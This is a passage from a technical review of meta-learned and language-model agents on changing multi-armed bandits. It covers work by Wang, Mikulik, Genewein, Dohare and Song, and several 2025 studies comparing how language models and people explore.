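1. At the start of an episode, they drew a new bandit at random and cleared the network's internal state.
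2. The network chose arms for the whole episode. At each step its input included its last choice and the resulting reward.
3. The training algorithm adjusted the weights to increase total reward.
4. After many episodes, they froze the weights and tested the network on new bandits.

The same weights have to work for every bandit, so the network can do well only by using its memory of past rewards to infer which bandit it is playing. This approach is called meta-learning because slow training produces a network that can learn quickly.

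In one experiment, two arms succeeded with probabilities p and 1 − p, and p jumped at random times. The jumps were rare in some episodes and frequent in others, and the network could infer which kind of episode it was in only from the rewards. It had lower regret than UCB, Thompson sampling and a simple rule that moves its estimate of the chosen arm halfway toward each new reward. That rule was then fitted to the network's choices, with the step size allowed to vary instead of being fixed at one half. The best-fitting step size was larger in episodes with frequent jumps, so the network had learned to forget faster when conditions changed faster. In sliding-window UCB, by contrast, a designer or a second bandit algorithm has to choose how fast to forget.

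However, the competing algorithms had disadvantages. UCB never discarded old data, and Thompson sampling assumed the same speed of change in every episode. The two success probabilities also always added up to 1, so each reward was equally informative about both arms, and the network never needed to test a neglected arm. The experiment therefore shows that the network can track changes at a suitable speed, but not whether it would explore.

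A different experiment by Wang and colleagues did require giving up reward for information, although the rewards stayed fixed within each five-step episode. One of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and the amount indicated which arm gave 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, which earns 20.55 on average. Trying the ten arms in random order until one gives 5, as Thompson sampling does, earns 11 on average.

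### How close training comes to the Bayesian optimum

This kind of training maximizes average reward over bandits drawn from some distribution. A Bayesian agent that uses that distribution as its prior maximizes the same quantity, so if training finds the best possible policy, that policy is Bayes-optimal.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with Bayes-optimal agents on problems with a known optimal solution, including four kinds of two-armed bandit. On the bandits, the networks earned almost exactly as much as a policy based on the Gittins index. The researchers could also approximately convert the networks' internal states into the Bayesian agent's record of past results, and vice versa, so the two contained much the same information. But each bandit stayed fixed for its 20 steps, so these results do not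 cover change within an episode.

In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained networks purely to predict the next digit in sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The probability of a one stayed constant for a while and then jumped without notice. In one version, a jump occurred at the midpoint of the sequence with probability ½, and if it did, the same rule applied to each half, and so on. For this rule and one other, an efficient algorithm computes the exact Bayesian prediction. The best networks of nearly every type came very close to it, including transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. When jumps came at regular intervals, the networks learned to expect each one at the right step, before any digit had revealed it.

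The networks did less well with other patterns of change. When Genewein and colleagues tested them on segments of uniformly random length, networks trained on the midpoint rule performed much like the exact algorithm for that rule, whose assumption was now also wrong. On sequences of up to 4,096 digits, predictions got worse but did not break down. A trained network thus has assumptions about how the world changes, as a Bayesian does, but they can be hard to identify because nobody has written them down.

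Bayes-optimal agents maximize expected reward, so they do not plan for the worst case as RATS does. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes a modified form of training that makes agents sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge. Standard training does not produce this caution, even when it works perfectly.

### When a network loses the ability to learn

A network with frozen weights can adapt only to the kinds of change that its training prepared it for. Continuing to train it does not reliably remove this limit, because long training can damage its ability to learn. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and co-authors, including Sutton, reported in *Nature* that networks trained with standard deep-learning methods gradually lose this ability, called plasticity, as they train on one new task after another. Eventually their networks learned no better than a shallow network. Plasticity also declined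 in reinforcement learning, for instance when a simulated robot had to walk on ground whose friction changed at intervals.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values. This small, constant disturbance keeps the learner from becoming too committed to the past. The fixed share method does something similar by giving every option a minimum weight, so that a neglected one can recover quickly. Continual backpropagation acts on the network's capacity to learn, but it does not make the agent test neglected arms or avoid states that it cannot leave.

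### A network that looks for future information

Wang and colleagues' networks learned the value of an informative arm from reward alone. Song and colleagues instead built the search for information into the rule for choosing arms. Their algorithm, FIDS, weighs an arm's expected reward against how much the arm reveals about which arms will be best in the future, and they trained a network to estimate both.

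The network uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model. From the history of choices and rewards, it predicts each arm's next reward and which arms will be best over the next k steps. To measure how informative an arm is, the program draws 16 possible rewards from the network's prediction, adds each in turn to the history, and calculates how much this reduces the uncertainty in the network's prediction of future best arms. The training data contain every arm's reward at every step, including arms nobody chose, and the best arm at each step. A simulator can provide this information, but most real records don't include it.

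Song and colleagues compared this system with UCB, with a network trained to imitate Thompson sampling, and with a trained version of information-directed sampling, which values only information about the current best arm. The first test had three arms and 50 independent pairs of rounds. In the first round of each pair, either arm 1 or arm 2 gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 0. Arm 3 gave ½, ¼ or ⅙, depending on whether arm 1, 2 or 3 would give 1 in the second round. An agent that guesses in both rounds earns 0.83 per pair on average. Pulling arm 3 first gives up 0.19 on average but guarantees the full reward in the second round, for an average total of 1.31. The trained FIDS policy used this strategy, while the networks that imitated Thompson sampling and information-directed sampling never learned to exploit arm 3.

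In the second test, the rewards of six arms changed after round 50 of 100. Before the change, the sixth arm was never the best, but its mean reward indicated which two arms would be best afterward. FIDS performed about as well as its competitors in the first half while also pulling the sixth arm, and after the change it mostly pulled the two best arms.

When the sixth arm's reward was noisy, a longer lookahead led the network to pull that arm earlier and adapt faster. The 15 possible pairs corresponded to means only 0.033 apart, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so one pull could not reliably identify the pair. A five-step lookahead gives the network a reason to pull the arm from round 46 on, which allows five pulls before the change, while a one-step lookahead gives it a reason to do so only in round 50.

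These results show that a trained system can hedge against a coming change by collecting information about it, at least in environments designed with an informative arm.

### Language models on drifting payoffs

A language model can play a bandit using a written record of its earlier choices and rewards. It was not trained mainly on bandit problems, so the argument that meta-learning leads to Bayes-optimal play does not apply directly.

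Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, tested six language models on a drifting bandit with four arms and 300 rounds. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and three that can reason at length before answering: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. The arms began with mean payoffs of 20, 40, 60 and 80 points. Each mean then moved at random while drifting back toward 50, at a rate that would halve its distance from 50 about every 42 rounds without the random moves. The researchers compared the models with 31 people who had played the same game in an earlier laboratory study.

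To separate different reasons for exploring, they fitted a model in which the probability of choosing an arm is proportional to

exp(β[Q + φS + ρR]).

Q is the arm's estimated payoff, and S is the uncertainty of that estimate, which generally grows while the player neglects the arm. R is 1 if the player chose the arm in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A lower β makes choices more random, and a positive φ draws the player to uncertain arms. Simulated players designed to resemble people had a φ of about 0.9 and a ρ of about 5.4. With these values, a neglected arm with the same estimated payoff as the current arm becomes more attractive once its uncertainty is about 6 points greater.

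The language models explored neglected arms less purposefully than people did, and all three basic models chose more randomly. When the researchers asked them to think aloud, φ rose for Gemini and DeepSeek but remained negative, so these models still tended to avoid uncertain arms. Thinking aloud did not raise φ for GPT-4o-mini. In o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, more reasoning raised φ and made choices less random, but φ remained well below the human level. But in a simpler bandit with two arms and fixed means, reasoning brought some models up to or above the human level.

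The basic models also accumulated regret much faster than people on the drifting bandit. People had the lowest regret overall, lower than UCB, Thompson sampling and a rule that explores at random. Reasoning brought some models close to the human level, so a model can collect about as much reward as a person without exploring the same way. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may explore better.

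### Language models after a sudden change

Payoffs in that game changed gradually, so it could not show how soon a model switches after an abrupt change. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested this with Centaur, a language model trained to reproduce people's choices in psychology experiments. One of two arms was more likely to give a reward until trial 50, when the arms' reward probabilities swapped. On average, Centaur shifted only weakly toward the new best arm. The shift varied widely between runs and did not occur in some runs, even though Centaur's training data included a similar task with several reversals.

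A model can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* describes a simple model that tends to repeat earlier choices. It predicts human choices reasonably well because people often stay with the same arm, but it does not adapt to the reversal when it plays by itself.

People can switch options very quickly when the evidence is clear. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), the correct option was always rewarded and the other never was, and people made about 0.02 additional errors per reversal after the first missing reward. Centaur's task was harder because the better arm also sometimes gave no reward, so a single missing reward didn't prove that the better arm had changed.

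*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) includes a related test in which GPT-4o sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Over ten sessions with each of several prompts, it made more errors by sticking to an old rule than errors of other kinds. This is only weak evidence that it adapts slowly, because some of these errors are unavoidable when a player learns of a change by getting a card wrong.

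Language models can also support a bandit algorithm instead of choosing arms themselves. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes systems in which a language model supplies initial beliefs about the arms or helps the algorithm respond to changing conditions. According to the survey, most of this work still relies on simplified assumptions about how drift arises.

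### Options that can be lost

Every arm in these experiments stays available to the end, so the results cover only how agents explore and how fast they adapt, not whether they preserve options.

The earlier problem of two rooms with locking doors would be a good test of whether an agent keeps its options open, because that is the only reason to accept a lower reward to wait outside. The vanishing-door games that psychologists use are less suitable when payoffs are unknown or drift. Clicking on a neglected door in these games both keeps it available and reveals its current payoff, so a language model that kept returning to it might just be exploring.

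The theory of meta-learning predicts that a network trained on many versions of the two-room problem would learn to wait only if the coin toss occurred often enough in training to make waiting worthwhile. If the doors never locked during training, training would not have rewarded waiting, and the network might later walk straight into a room whose door locks behind it.
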